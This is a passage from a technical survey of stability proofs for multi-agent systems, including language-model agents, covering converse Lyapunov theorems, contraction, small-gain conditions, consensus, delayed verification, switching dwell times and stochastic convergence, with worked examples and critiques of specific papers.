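A *converse theorem* starts from stability and proves that V exists. In 1949 Massera proved one for asymptotically stable differential equations that are constant or periodic in time. His function adds up a suitable measure of the state's size along the whole future trajectory. In the mid-1950s Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil each showed that V can be smooth if the dynamics are continuous and the stability is uniform, according to Kellett's survey. Discrete-time versions also exist. For plain Lyapunov stability, V may have to depend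 on time even when the dynamics don't.

The construction is easiest to follow for exponential stability. Suppose |x(t)| ≤ κ·|x(0)|/λᵗ with λ > 1. Bof and colleagues define V at a state as the sum of the squared sizes of the next N states, counting the present one:

V(x(0)) = |x(0)|² + |x(1)|² + … + |x(N−1)|².

After one round, the sum V drops the term |x(0)|² and adds |x(N)|². The added term is at most κ²/λ²ᴺ times the dropped term, so V decreases if N is large enough.

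Computing this V requires the trajectories, and knowing that it decreases requires knowing that they are stable, so V can't help prove their stability. The converse theorems do establish that failing to find a Lyapunov function proves nothing about stability, because the search may have covered the wrong functions.

*On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses a simple system, x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y. The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves global asymptotic stability, but no polynomial or ratio of polynomials does, because x can grow exponentially before it converges. Starting from (1, 10), for example, x first climbs to about 810.

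A newer example is more surprising. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture that a globally asymptotically stable system always has a polynomial Lyapunov function if its equations are polynomials whose terms all have the same degree. In terms of the distance r from the target and the angle θ, their system is

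r′ = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1), θ′ = r².

Liu and Fitzsimmons used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a system in which the distance to the target grows in some directions and shrinks in others, with a net decrease over each full turn. The function V = r²·e^(−5 sin 2θ), where r is the distance and θ the direction, compensates for the direction and satisfies V′ = −2r²V, which proves stability. But no polynomial strictly decreases along all the trajectories, so a search through polynomials of increasing degree would never find one that does. No function with a convergent power series at the target strictly decreases along the trajectories even locally. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean.

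### A stable matrix whose trajectories first grow

Suppose two agents each halve their own error every round, but twice the second agent's error also spills over to the first:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 2y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t).

The matrix of this rule has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). A linear rule is globally asymptotically stable exactly when all eigenvalues of its matrix (the factors by which it multiplies certain vectors) have absolute value below 1. Here both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the system is stable. The table shows the trajectory that starts at (0, 1).

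| Round | State | Ordinary length √(x² + y²) | Weighted length √(x² + 16y²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 2.83 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 | 2.24 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.03125) | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The ordinary Euclidean length more than doubles in the first round, so it isn't a Lyapunov function. Someone who tried only this length might conclude that the system is unstable.

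To find a weight that works, try V = x² + py² with p unknown. After one round,

V(next) = (0.5x + 2y)² + p(0.5y)² = 0.25x² + 2xy + (4 + 0.25p)y².

Subtracting this from V and completing the square gives the drop:

V − V(next) = 0.75(x − 4y/3)² + (0.75p − 16/3)y².

The drop is positive for every state except the origin if and only if p > 64/9, or about 7.1. The Euclidean length has p = 1, which is too small. The larger weight better reflects the effect of the second agent's error, which soon causes a larger error in the first agent.

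With p = 16, each round multiplies the weighted length by at most (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The weighted length is never less than the ordinary length and never more than four times it. Writing z for the state (x, y), this means

|z(t)| ≤ 4 · 0.81ᵗ · |z(0)|.

So the ordinary length can grow at first, but to less than four times its starting value. *Contracting dynamical systems in Banach spaces* (2021) gives the general continuous-time version, in which the condition number of the weighting (how unevenly it stretches different directions) limits the overshoot. A weight of p = 10,000 would improve the factor from 0.81 to about 0.51 but raise the constant from 4 to 100.

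Guessing the form of V isn't necessary for a linear rule. If A is the matrix, one can choose V to drop by exactly x² + y² each round and solve the *Lyapunov equation* AᵀPA − P = −I for the symmetric matrix P of weights, where I is the identity matrix. The three unknown entries of P follow one after another, and the result is

V = (4/3)x² + (32/9)xy + (356/27)y².

At (0, 1) this is 13.19, and one round later it is 12.19. The function's value at any state is the sum of the squared ordinary lengths of that state and all later ones. This is the function from the converse theorem, with the sum continued forever. For a stable linear rule the equation has exactly one solution, so here, unlike in the nonlinear examples above, failing to find a quadratic certificate would prove that the rule isn't asymptotically stable.

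### Contraction

The direct method measures distance from a target, which someone has to identify first. Contraction compares two trajectories with each other and finds the target as a by-product. Stefan Banach published the central theorem in 1922. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, state it for a rule f on a set D of states with a distance d. It has three hypotheses:

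1. D is *complete*: if the members of a sequence in D get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence has a limit in D.
2. The rule never leaves D: if x is in D, so is f(x).
3. There is one number c < 1 such that d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) for all x and y in D.

Then D, if it isn't empty, contains exactly one equilibrium q, and from every start d(x(t), q) ≤ cᵗ·d(x(0), q).

All three conditions are necessary. Halving contracts the positive numbers, but that set isn't complete, and the equilibrium, 0, lies outside it. The rule x/2 + 3 halves every distance between numbers from 0 to 4, but it takes 4 to 5, outside that range, and its equilibrium is 6. The rule x + 1/x brings any two numbers from 1 upwards closer together, but the factor approaches 1 for large numbers, so no single factor below 1 works for all pairs. This rule has no equilibrium, and starting from 1 it gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and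 so on, growing without limit.

The proof rests on the length of successive steps. If the first step has length s, the next has length at most cs, then c²s, and so on. The steps add up to at most s/(1 − c), so the states get arbitrarily close to one another, and completeness supplies a limit. There can't be two equilibria, because a round would have to bring them closer while leaving both in place. The same sum gives a bound that anyone can calculate without knowing q:

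d(x, q) ≤ d(x, f(x))/(1 − c).

With c = 0.8, for example, an agent whose next step has length 0.1 is at most 0.5 from the equilibrium.

The matrix rule above is a contraction in the weighted length, with c = 0.81, because the difference between two trajectories follows the same matrix as the trajectories. It isn't a contraction in the ordinary length, which can grow by a factor of up to 2.12 in a round. The rule by which three agents average one another's numbers isn't a contraction in any distance, because it conserves the overall mean. Davydov and Bullo explain that a system with a conserved quantity always depends partly on where it started. A proof can instead apply Banach's theorem to the differences between the agents, which shrink by half.

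If a system is contracting on only part of its state space, a proof must still establish the second hypothesis, that some convex set within that part is one no trajectory leaves. Davydov and Bullo describe the task as finding a region where distances shrink and then finding such a set inside it. It is tempting to skip the second step because most of the calculation is already done by then.

Banach's theorem also has converses. Daskalakis and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the space and on convergence near the equilibrium, if a continuous rule converges to a unique equilibrium from every starting point, then for every c between 0 and 1 there is a distance in which the rule contracts by the factor c. Their example is power iteration, which finds the dominant eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. The usual distances between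 vectors don't shrink at every step, but Daskalakis and colleagues construct one that does.

So failing to contract in the obvious distance isn't evidence of instability. Since a suitable distance can be built for every c, a factor of 0.1 in one of them doesn't by itself show how fast the system converges in the distance that matters. A proof that uses such a distance must also show how it relates to the ordinary one, as the factor of four did for the weighted length.

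### Contraction with error

Real agents follow the intended rule only approximately. Suppose f contracts with factor a, and the actual next state is always within b of f(x(t)). Let e(t) be the distance of x(t) from the equilibrium q. Going from x(t+1) to q by way of f(x(t)) can't be shorter than going directly, so

e(t+1) ≤ a·e(t) + b.

Applying this repeatedly gives

e(t) ≤ aᵗ·e(0) + b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹) = aᵗ·e(0) + b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a).

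The first term shrinks to zero, and the second never exceeds b/(1 − a). If e(t) has a limit, that limit is at most b/(1 − a). If e(t) keeps fluctuating, every number above b/(1 − a) is an ultimate bound. The factor 1/(1 − a) is the gain, which was 5 in the earlier example with a = 0.8.

In the matrix example, an error of ordinary length 1 can have weighted length 4. With a = 0.81, the formula guarantees that the state ends up within about 21 of the target. A constant error of (0, 1) takes the state to (8, 2), which is 8.2 from the target. The guarantee is correct but loose, which is common when one number covers every direction and every sequence of errors.

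If the rule contracts only within a distance R of q, the proof must show that errors don't push the state out of that region. A state at distance R can be at distance aR + b after one round, so this requires b ≤ (1 − a)R. Larger errors can move the state to where the inequality for e(t+1) no longer holds.

People running the system usually can't observe e(t), but they can observe the length s of the last step. *Quantitative fixed-point theorems with verifiable hypotheses* (2026) combines this kind of observation with the known size of the errors to decide when to stop a computation. By the same reasoning as above, the distance from q before the step was at most (s + b)/(1 − a). With a = 0.8, b = 1 and a last step of 0.5, this bound is 7.5, so agents that have almost stopped moving may still be some distance from the equilibrium.

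### Faults that sink proofs

Each of the following mistakes can occur in an argument whose algebra is otherwise correct.

1. Assuming the contraction that was to be shown. An author supposes that |x(t+1) − q| ≤ 0.9·|x(t) − q| and concludes that |x(t) − q| ≤ 0.9ᵗ·|x(0) − q|. The conclusion follows, but all the difficulty was in the assumption. If agents actually follow x(t+1) = x(t) + s(q − x(t)), the factor is |1 − s|. It is 0.9 for s = 0.1 and 1.5 for s = 2.5, so the proof has to derive a limit on s from how the agents work.

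2. Checking the decrease only at sampled points. Take f(x) = x/2 + x·sin²(πx) and V = x². At every whole number except 0, V falls to a quarter. But the trajectory from 1 goes to 0.5, then to 0.75, and stays there. Samples can support a proof if the change in V varies by at most L per unit of distance and every state is within h of a sample. A drop of more than Lh at each sample then covers the states in between. Near the target the drop itself goes to zero, so that region needs a separate argument.

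3. Stating a local result as global. The rule f(x) = 0.5x + x² has slope 0.5 at the target 0, which proves asymptotic stability for starts close enough to it. But 0.5 is another equilibrium, and a start at 0.6 goes to 0.66, then 0.77, and grows without limit.

4. Reading non-strict decrease as convergence. Under x(t+1) = −x(t), the function V = x² never rises. V even converges, since it is constant, but a state that starts at 5 alternates between −5 and 5.

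5. Using a function that refers to an unknown target. An author defines V = (x − q)², where q is the right answer, and asserts that discussion lowers it. In the earlier example the right answer was 40, but the rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 14 settled at 70. A state of 45 moves to 50, and V rises from 25 to 100. V falls from every other state only if q is 70. The length of the next step, |f(x) − x|, needs no such knowledge. It shrinks by a fifth every round, which proves that the agents settle somewhere.

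## How coupling, delay and switching can destabilise a group of agents

Stable agents can form an unstable group. Suppose that each of two agents halves its own error every round, and that c times the other agent's error spills over to it:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + c·y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + c·x(t).

Adding the two equations shows that x + y is multiplied by 0.5 + c each round, and subtracting them shows that x − y is multiplied by 0.5 − c. The pair is asymptotically stable exactly when both factors lie between −1 and 1, that is, when c is between −0.5 and 0.5. At c = 0.6, the agents' shared error grows by 10% each round, reaching 2.6 times its starting size after ten rounds. The difference between them shrinks to a tenth of its size each round, so someone who monitored only disagreement would miss the instability.

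In the earlier matrix example, a spillover of 2 did no lasting harm because it went only one way. Here each agent's error comes back to it through the other.

### The small-gain theorem

To rule out this kind of growth, it is enough to know how strongly each agent responds to the other. Let X be the largest size that the first agent's error reaches up to some round, and Y the same for the second. If each agent is input-to-state stable and its gain is a constant factor, then

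X ≤ p + gY and Y ≤ q + hX.

Here g and h are the two gains, while p and q cover the starting errors and outside disturbances. The *small-gain theorem*, a version of which George Zames proved in 1966, guarantees that the errors stay bounded if gh < 1. The proof is short. Putting the second inequality into the first gives X ≤ p + gq + ghX, and therefore

X ≤ (p + gq)/(1 − gh).

The same argument bounds Y. Neither bound depends on the round, so both hold forever.

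Showing that the errors die out takes one more step, which is to treat the halfway point of the run as a new start. As the second half gets longer, the effect of the state at the halfway point fades, and p and q shrink to the parts that disturbances cause. Without disturbances, the same formula then gives an eventual error of zero. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) also uses this step for larger groups.

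In the example, an agent's gain from the other's error is c/(1 − 0.5) = 2c. The condition is therefore 4c² < 1, so the size of c must again be below 0.5. The formula also shows that coupling can enlarge errors even when the pair is stable. If each agent is subject to disturbances of up to 1, an agent on its own ends up with an error of at most 2. With c = 0.4, the bound for the pair is (2 + 0.8 · 2)/(1 − 0.64) = 10, and a constant disturbance of 1 drives both agents' errors towards this bound.

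The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because gains measure the size of an effect but not its sign. If the first agent adds c times the second's error and the second subtracts c times the first's, then x² + y² is multiplied by 0.25 + c² each round. At c = 0.6 this factor is 0.61, so the pair is stable even though the product of the gains is 1.44.

Doll and Shames proved an input-output version in Lean. They dropped the usual assumption that the loop's equations have exactly one solution, so their bound holds for whatever solutions exist. For language models, the hard part is finding g and h. A gain has to hold for every input the other agent could produce, so the largest amplification in a sample of conversations is only a lower bound on the gain.

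### From two agents to fifty

For a larger group, put the gains in a matrix G, with the gain from agent j to agent i in row i and column j. Let X and p now be lists with one entry per agent. The inequalities become X ≤ p + GX, and substituting this into itself again and again gives

X ≤ p + Gp + G²p + G³p + …

The sum is finite for every p if the *spectral radius* of G, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. With two agents the spectral radius is √(gh), so this condition is the same as the earlier one. For gains that aren't constant factors, Dashkovskiy and colleagues require that the agents be unable, by some margin, to sustain one another's errors at any set of sizes. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) turns the condition into a certificate for the whole group. In the linear case, the certificate is the largest of the agents' own Lyapunov functions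 after each is divided by a suitable weight.

Suppose now that every agent halves its own error and adds 0.1 times the error of each other agent. With n agents, the shared error is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.1(n − 1) each round. This factor is 0.9 for five agents, 1 for six and 5.4 for fifty. Testing the agents in pairs wouldn't reveal the instability, since the product of the gains in each pair is only 0.04. If each agent instead adds 0.4 times the average of the others' errors, the factor is 0.9 for any number of agents.

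One proof can sometimes cover networks of every size. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) describes stability results for infinite networks. An early result required every gain to be below one, which the survey calls very conservative. If the agents are exponentially stable and have suitable Lyapunov functions and constant gains, the network is stable when the spectral radius of the gain operator is below one.

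### Agreement on a network

In many groups each agent hears only some of the others. *Consensus* is agreement that agents reach through such local exchanges. In a simple rule, each agent adds up its differences from its neighbours and moves towards them by s times the total:

x(t+1) = x(t) − s·L·x(t).

The matrix L is the *graph Laplacian*. Its diagonal entries are the number of neighbours each agent has, and its other entries are −1 where two agents are neighbours and 0 where they are not. For three agents that are all neighbours of one another, the rows are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

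If influence is always mutual, the agents' numbers are a sum of patterns, each with its own eigenvalue λ of L. Each round multiplies a pattern by 1 − sλ. The pattern in which everyone holds the same number has λ = 0, so it never changes. All the others die out exactly when the network is connected and s is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the averaging example from the beginning, three agents have λ = 3 and s = 0.5, so the factor is −0.5 and their gap halves each round. Two agents have λ = 2 and s = 1, so the factor is −1 and they swap numbers forever.

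The smallest nonzero eigenvalue, the *algebraic connectivity*, belongs to the slowest pattern. The table uses s = 0.25 throughout.

| Agents | Slowest factor in a ring | Rounds to halve that pattern | Factor when everyone hears everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 5 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 176 | −11.5 |

Adding agents to the ring slows agreement because information takes longer to travel around it, but the agents still agree eventually. When every agent hears every other, adding agents makes each one react to so many differences that it overshoots, and with more than eight agents the disagreement grows.

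A sparse network can also become unstable if the agents respond less directly. Tegling, Bamieh and Sandberg (2022), in *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics*, study agents that can't simply set their number. In the third-order case, an agent controls only how its acceleration changes, using its neighbours' relative positions, velocities and accelerations with fixed gains a₀, a₁ and a₂. When influence is mutual, their stability condition for each pattern becomes

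λ > a₀/(a₁a₂).

With all three gains equal to 1, a ring of five agents meets the stability condition because its algebraic connectivity is 1.38. A ring of six has a connectivity of 1, which is exactly on the boundary. A ring of seven has a connectivity of 0.75 and is unstable, even though the agents are the same.

Tegling and colleagues prove that for third-order and higher dynamics, no fixed gains keep a group stable at every size if the network's algebraic connectivity falls towards zero as it grows, as it does in planar networks. With fixed gains, a group that anyone can join is therefore stable only up to some size. One remedy is to let neighbourhoods grow with the group. In a ring of N agents without a leader, neighbourhoods proportional to N^(2/3) can be enough. Another is to let each agent measure its own state directly instead of only its differences from others.

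### Disturbances along a chain

Suppose that agents stand in a line and each one passes errors only to the next:

eₖ(t+1) = 0.5eₖ(t) + 0.6eₖ₋₁(t).

Any finite line is exponentially stable, because it has no loop. All the eigenvalues of its gain matrix are zero, so it easily passes the small-gain test. But the gain from each agent to the next is 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2. If the leader has a constant error of 1, the fifth follower ends up with an error of 2.5 and the fiftieth with about 9,100.

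*String stability* rules this out. The term comes from research on platoons, which are lines of automatically driven vehicles. Definitions vary, but according to *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022), all of them require that disturbances don't grow along the line, however long it is. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) states this precisely, using bounds that don't depend on the line's length, so vehicles can join or leave without a new proof. A stability proof for five agents may rely on a constant that is useless for fifty, and readers can't tell this from the word "stable" alone.

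Where the disturbances enter also matters. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) distinguishes a single local disturbance from disturbances on all vehicles at once. If the spillover in the example is 0.5, the gain is 1, and a constant error in the leader reaches every follower at its original size. But if every follower also adds an error of 1 in each round, the error grows by 2 with each agent along the line, without limit.

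Tegling and colleagues treat string instability as a failure of performance, since the line of cars as a whole can still be stable even when a disturbance grows on its way to the last car.

A platoon of vehicles with constant spacing can be string stable if the leader broadcasts its movements to all the others. For a line of language models that edit one another's work, the nearest equivalent is probably to show every agent the original task as well as its predecessor's output, though the analogy doesn't prove that this would make the line stable.

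### Late corrections

Late feedback can also destabilise a group. Du and Chan treat a language model's response time as a control delay, and a failed call as a lost message that leaves the old setting in force. With a delay, the next round depends on earlier errors as well as present ones, so the state has to include the recent history.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, applies this to agents whose claims a verifier checks. The study appeared in June 2026, and a revised version followed in September. Some agents, the correctors, always hold the truth. The errors e of the remaining agents follow

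e(t+1) = (I − ηL_g)·e(t) − ηκ·e(t−δ) + ηg.

The first term represents debate, in which agents move towards their neighbours with step size η. L_g is the *grounded Laplacian*, which is L without the rows and columns of the correctors. The second term represents verification of strength κ, which responds to the error from δ rounds earlier. The last term is a constant pull from faulty agents.

If influence is mutual, the errors again split into separate patterns. Apart from the constant pull, each follows

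x(t+1) = a·x(t) − b·x(t−δ), with a = 1 − ημ and b = ηκ,

where μ is the pattern's eigenvalue of L_g. The number b is the *dose*, the share of the old error that the verifier subtracts each round. In the slow-mode limit μ is close to 0 and a is close to 1, so debate hardly reduces the pattern and almost all correction comes from the late verifier. Large sparse groups approach this limit. *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (2019) reports that the smallest grounded eigenvalue always shrinks as a network with mutual influence grows, if the number of neighbours stays bounded.

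To find the critical dose for a = 1, try x(t) = zᵗ. This solves the equation if

b = z^δ·(1 − z).

For a small positive dose, every solution z has absolute value below 1, so errors die out. Stability ends when some z reaches absolute value 1, which means z = e^(iθ) for an angle θ. Then 1 − z has size 2·sin(θ/2) and angle (θ − π)/2. Since b is a positive number, the angles on the right must add up to zero or a full number of turns. The smallest solution comes from

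δθ + (θ − π)/2 = 0, so θ = π/(2δ + 1).

Comparing sizes gives the critical dose, 2·sin(θ/2) = 2·sin(π/(4δ + 2)). Larger angles need larger doses, so this is the first crossing. Itkin proves that stability doesn't return at higher doses. At the critical dose the error repeats every 2π/θ = 4δ + 2 rounds.

| Delay in rounds | Critical dose | Period of the oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
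| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |

With a delay of one round and a dose of 1, for example, the error cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 because the verifier keeps subtracting an error that the agents no longer have. At a dose of 0.7, a verifier with no delay would remove 70% of the error every round, but a delay of two rounds makes the error grow.

If the verifier is at least one round late, the dose limit for patterns that debate reduces is at least as high as the limit for patterns it does not reduce. For a delay of 2, the exact limit for the reduced patterns is (√(a² + 4) − a)/2, which is 0.647 at a = 0.9. With an immediate verifier, their limit is 1 + a, which is below the limit of 2 for the other patterns. So if the delay is at least one round and η is small enough that no a is negative, any dose below the value in the table for that delay is safe for a group of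 any size.

Even in a stable group, a constant pull g leaves a lasting error, which is g/κ in the slow-mode limit. A stronger verifier reduces this error until the dose reaches the critical value, and then the group oscillates.

Itkin also asks where to put a limited number of correctors. In a test on three groups of five agents, joined in a chain, eight correctors were placed one at a time, with each position chosen by its effect. This cut a measure of average error from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random positions and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most neighbours. The revised version clarifies that the method's theoretical guarantee covers this measure and not the mean-square error.

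### What the tests of the delay model support

Itkin first simulated eight agents with a verifier whose correction levels off for large errors. The critical strengths κ in the table are high because the step size η is small.

| Delay | Predicted critical strength | Strength at which oscillation began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.30 | 16.57 |
| 2 | 10.21 | 10.38 |
| 3 | 7.45 | 7.57 |

The ratio is 1.017 each time. The June version attributed the excess to the levelling off, but 1.017 is also the size of one step in the simulation's search through possible strengths. The September version claims only that the simulation brackets the threshold at that resolution. The simulation is a good check of the algebra, but it can't show that language models follow the equation because it doesn't include any language models.

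In the main language-model experiment, agents estimated eight quantities with known true values. In each round, a program subtracted half of an earlier error from an agent's current estimate and showed the agent the result as a suggestion. Agents had instructions to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge. With the longer delay, the average estimate swung to both sides of the truth in 96% to 100% of runs for five of the six models and in 58% for the sixth. With the shorter delay, this happened in 0% to 4% of runs.

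The June version presented this as confirmation of the theory, with delays of 1 and 6. An audit then found that the program had used information one round newer than labelled, so the delays were 0 and 5. The comparison still holds, because a dose of 0.5 is below the critical value of 2 for a delay of 0 and above the critical value of 0.285 for a delay of 5. But the June version was wrong to count a dose of 1.5 at the shorter delay as unstable, because without a delay the error changes sign and halves each round.

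A more serious limitation is that the experimenter built the delayed rule into the suggestions and told the agents to follow them. As the September version acknowledges, the experiment shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction. It doesn't show that a model checking claims in the ordinary way corrects in proportion to an old error, or that the swings would persist beyond the 22 recorded states. The original plan was to compare only runs in which the estimates moved appreciably, but two of the five models had no such runs at the shorter delay, so the planned comparison couldn't be made for them.

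The June version also concluded that checking facts against evidence removes the oscillation. It argued that the distance from the truth can't go below zero, so it can't overshoot. In September Itkin gave a counterexample in which faulty agents add 1 to the distance each round and the verifier subtracts the previous round's error, up to a maximum of 2. The distance then goes 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and repeats forever without becoming negative.

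A new experiment with 400 factual questions didn't settle the matter. Three agents debated against four peers with fixed wrong answers, and the verifier was either immediate or five rounds late. Itkin measured how much the share of wrong answers fluctuated in the second half of each debate. The agents often declined to answer, and the result depends on how the missing answers are filled in. On the 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the average effect of the delay could lie anywhere from −0.142 to +0.134, so delay could have made the answers more or less steady.

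The June version described the worst case as the one where messages between agents are as late as the verifier's corrections. The September version no longer claims this as a general rule. It keeps an exact result for equal delays, where the critical dose applies to the sum η(μ + κ) because debate and verification both respond to old errors. The threshold is proved for the equation, but whether real verifiers follow the equation is still an open question.

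### Switching between stable rules

A group's rule can also change during a run, for instance when a supervisor picks a different workflow. Consider a group with two modes. Mode 1 is the earlier example, in which two agents halve their own errors and twice the second agent's error spills over to the first. In mode 2, twice the first agent's error spills over to the second instead. Each mode is exponentially stable on its own.

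The *dwell time* is how long the system stays in one mode before it switches. The table shows the long-run change in the errors over a full cycle, with the same number of rounds in each mode.

| Rounds in each mode | Factor per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Each mode first passes an amplified version of one agent's error to the other, then shrinks both errors. If the system switches modes too early, the errors are still near their peak when the next mode starts amplifying them. A dwell time of four rounds is slightly too short to prevent this.

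A Lyapunov function for each mode gives a guarantee of stability without this calculation. The weighted length √(x² + 16y²) shrinks to at most 0.81 of its value in each round of mode 1, and √(16x² + y²) does the same in mode 2. Changing from one length to the other at a switch can multiply the value by up to 4. The group is therefore stable if 4 · 0.81ᵏ is below 1, where k is the number of rounds in each mode, which requires k to be at least 7. The true minimum is 5, so the guarantee is somewhat conservative.

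### A shared stability budget

Eslami and Yu, whose study dates from March 2026, extend this reasoning to an agent that also adapts its parameters and responds late. Suppose that V falls at a rate of at least γ while the mode and the parameters stay fixed. Their condition, without two terms for rearranging the workflow and revising goals, is

γ − Lρ − KT − (ln ν)/τ > 0.

The parameters change at a speed of at most ρ, and L measures how strongly this can raise V. T is the total delay, and K is how much each second of delay reduces the decay margin. Each switch can multiply V by up to ν. If the average dwell time is τ, switches over a long period S multiply V by at most about ν^(S/τ), which is growth at the rate (ln ν)/τ. All these effects reduce the same decay margin, so Eslami and Yu call the condition a *stability budget*.

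Their simulation uses γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2, L = 0.8 and K = 2.5.

| Case | Adaptation | Delay | Switching | What remains of 0.609 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.15, T = 0.03 s, τ = 4 s | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| ρ = 3.5, T = 0.20 s, τ = 0.4 s | 2.800 | 0.500 | 1.971 | −4.662 |

The first case converged and the second diverged. The formula also gives the trade-offs between the mechanisms. With the adaptation and delay of the first case, the dwell time must exceed 1.9 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.15 seconds, the dwell time must exceed 6.9 seconds, and at 0.20 seconds no dwell time is long enough.

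In a group, different agents may control different terms. If the margin is 0.609 and three agents each use 0.25, each would look safe when checked alone, but together they would use 0.75 and exceed the margin. Eslami and Yu conclude that the agents need a shared budget or a supervisor. To limit switching, they propose *hysteresis*, where the agent changes mode only after a score has crossed a band of half-width h. If the score changes by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart.

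Without adaptation or delay, the formula predicts stability for dwell times above 1.30 seconds. In the simulation, the boundary was at about 1.2 seconds according to the text and about 1.35 according to the figure caption. Both values are close to the prediction, but this agreement doesn't test the theorem, because Eslami and Yu took γ from an eigenvalue of the second mode's matrix, whereas the theorem needs a rate at which a suitable V falls in every mode. Their equation also contains a delayed feedback term, which still acts when the delay is zero. Including it lowers the second mode's slowest decay rate from 0.609 to about 0.10.

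A calculation with the paper's matrices shows that an average dwell time above 1.30 seconds does not guarantee stability. If the system has zero delay and repeatedly spends 2.2 seconds in the second mode and then 0.6 seconds in the first, its average dwell time is 1.4 seconds, but its state grows about 2.2-fold per cycle. The 1.30-second boundary came from a simulation that switched modes based on the sign of one variable, and it is specific to that rule.

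For similar reasons, the two cases in the table are weak evidence. The equation for the physical system doesn't contain the adapting parameter, so adaptation counts against the budget but doesn't affect the state. In the unstable case, the effects counted against the budget add up to more than eight times the margin, which is little evidence of where the boundary lies. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the remainder a reliable leading indicator of instability, but their condition is only sufficient for stability. A system can exceed the budget and still be stable, as the switching example was with dwell times of five and six rounds.

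### Hypotheses that no adapting agent can meet

The theorem behind the full budget, Theorem 2, has a deeper problem in its latest version. Write ξ for the physical state and memory, θ for the adapting parameters and d for the design variables, such as goals. The theorem assumes that, for some positive constants m and γ,

1. V is at least m(|ξ|² + |θ|² + |d|²), and
2. if θ and d are frozen, the motion of ξ alone makes V fall at a rate of at least γV.

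These assumptions contradict each other unless θ and d are zero. If θ is constant and nonzero, the first assumption implies that V is always at least m|θ|², which is positive, but the second implies that V decays to zero.

The contradiction can be shown at a single point, without following a trajectory. With θ and d frozen, V grows without limit as ξ does, so it has a minimum as a function of ξ. At that minimum, the slope of V with respect to ξ is zero, so no motion of ξ can lower V. But the second assumption requires V to fall at a rate of at least γm|θ|². For example, if ξ′ = −ξ and V = ξ² + θ², then at ξ = 0 and θ = 1, ξ doesn't move and V stays at 1.

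The theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. However, no system with nonzero parameters satisfies those assumptions, so the theorem does not apply to the adapting agents for which Eslami and Yu intended it.

Theorem 1, which covers adaptation and switching without delay, does not have this problem. It assumes that V is bounded above and below by multiples of |x|², where x is only the physical state, so V can reach zero whatever the parameters are. The system x′ = −(1 + θ²)x with V = x² meets this assumption, and V falls at a rate of at least 2V for every θ. The theorem also proves less, because it shows only that x converges and assumes that θ never leaves a bounded region.

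Theorem 2 can be repaired in the same way, by bounding V by multiples of |ξ|² only, assuming that θ and d never leave a bounded region, and concluding that ξ converges exponentially while θ and d stay bounded. The existing proof needs little change, because it mainly uses the fact that V falls between switches and rises only by a limited amount at each one.

The assumption about delay also needs repair. It limits the effect of the delay to a multiple of the present value of V, but that effect depends on past states. If the state was 1 a moment ago and is 0.01 now, the effect can be far larger than that limit. Eslami and Yu's separate result on delay and switching avoids this problem by computing V from the whole recent history, and the repaired theorem could do the same.

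Even then, the theorem would require ξ = 0 to be an equilibrium for every permitted θ and d, so parameters could change how the system approaches its target but could not move the target. An agent that revises its goals usually moves its target, so a proof would have to measure the distance from the moving target and treat the target's movement as a disturbance. The resulting ultimate bound would depend on how fast the goals change.

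## Noise and the convergence of learning rules

Language models generate text partly at random, and learning agents update on random samples of data. The earlier definitions of stability have several probabilistic versions for such systems, and a system can meet one but fail another.

### Convergence when the rule is random

Let x(t) be the error after t rounds, P a probability, and E a mean over all possible runs.

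- The error converges to zero *almost surely* if, with probability 1, a run's trajectory converges to zero.
- It converges *in mean square* if E[x(t)²] goes to zero.
- It converges *in probability* if, for every ε > 0, P(|x(t)| > ε) goes to zero.

Each of the first two implies the third, but neither implies the other. Suppose that each round multiplies an error by 1.8 or 0.4 with equal chance. The mean error then grows by 10% a round. But one rise and one fall multiply the error by 0.72, and a long run has almost as many rises as falls, so the error goes to zero almost surely. If the error starts at 1, then after 100 rounds its mean is about 13,800, but its median is 0.00000007 and 98% of runs are below 1. The mean comes from extremely rare runs with about 82 rises, so the average of a thousand test runs would almost certainly be far too low.

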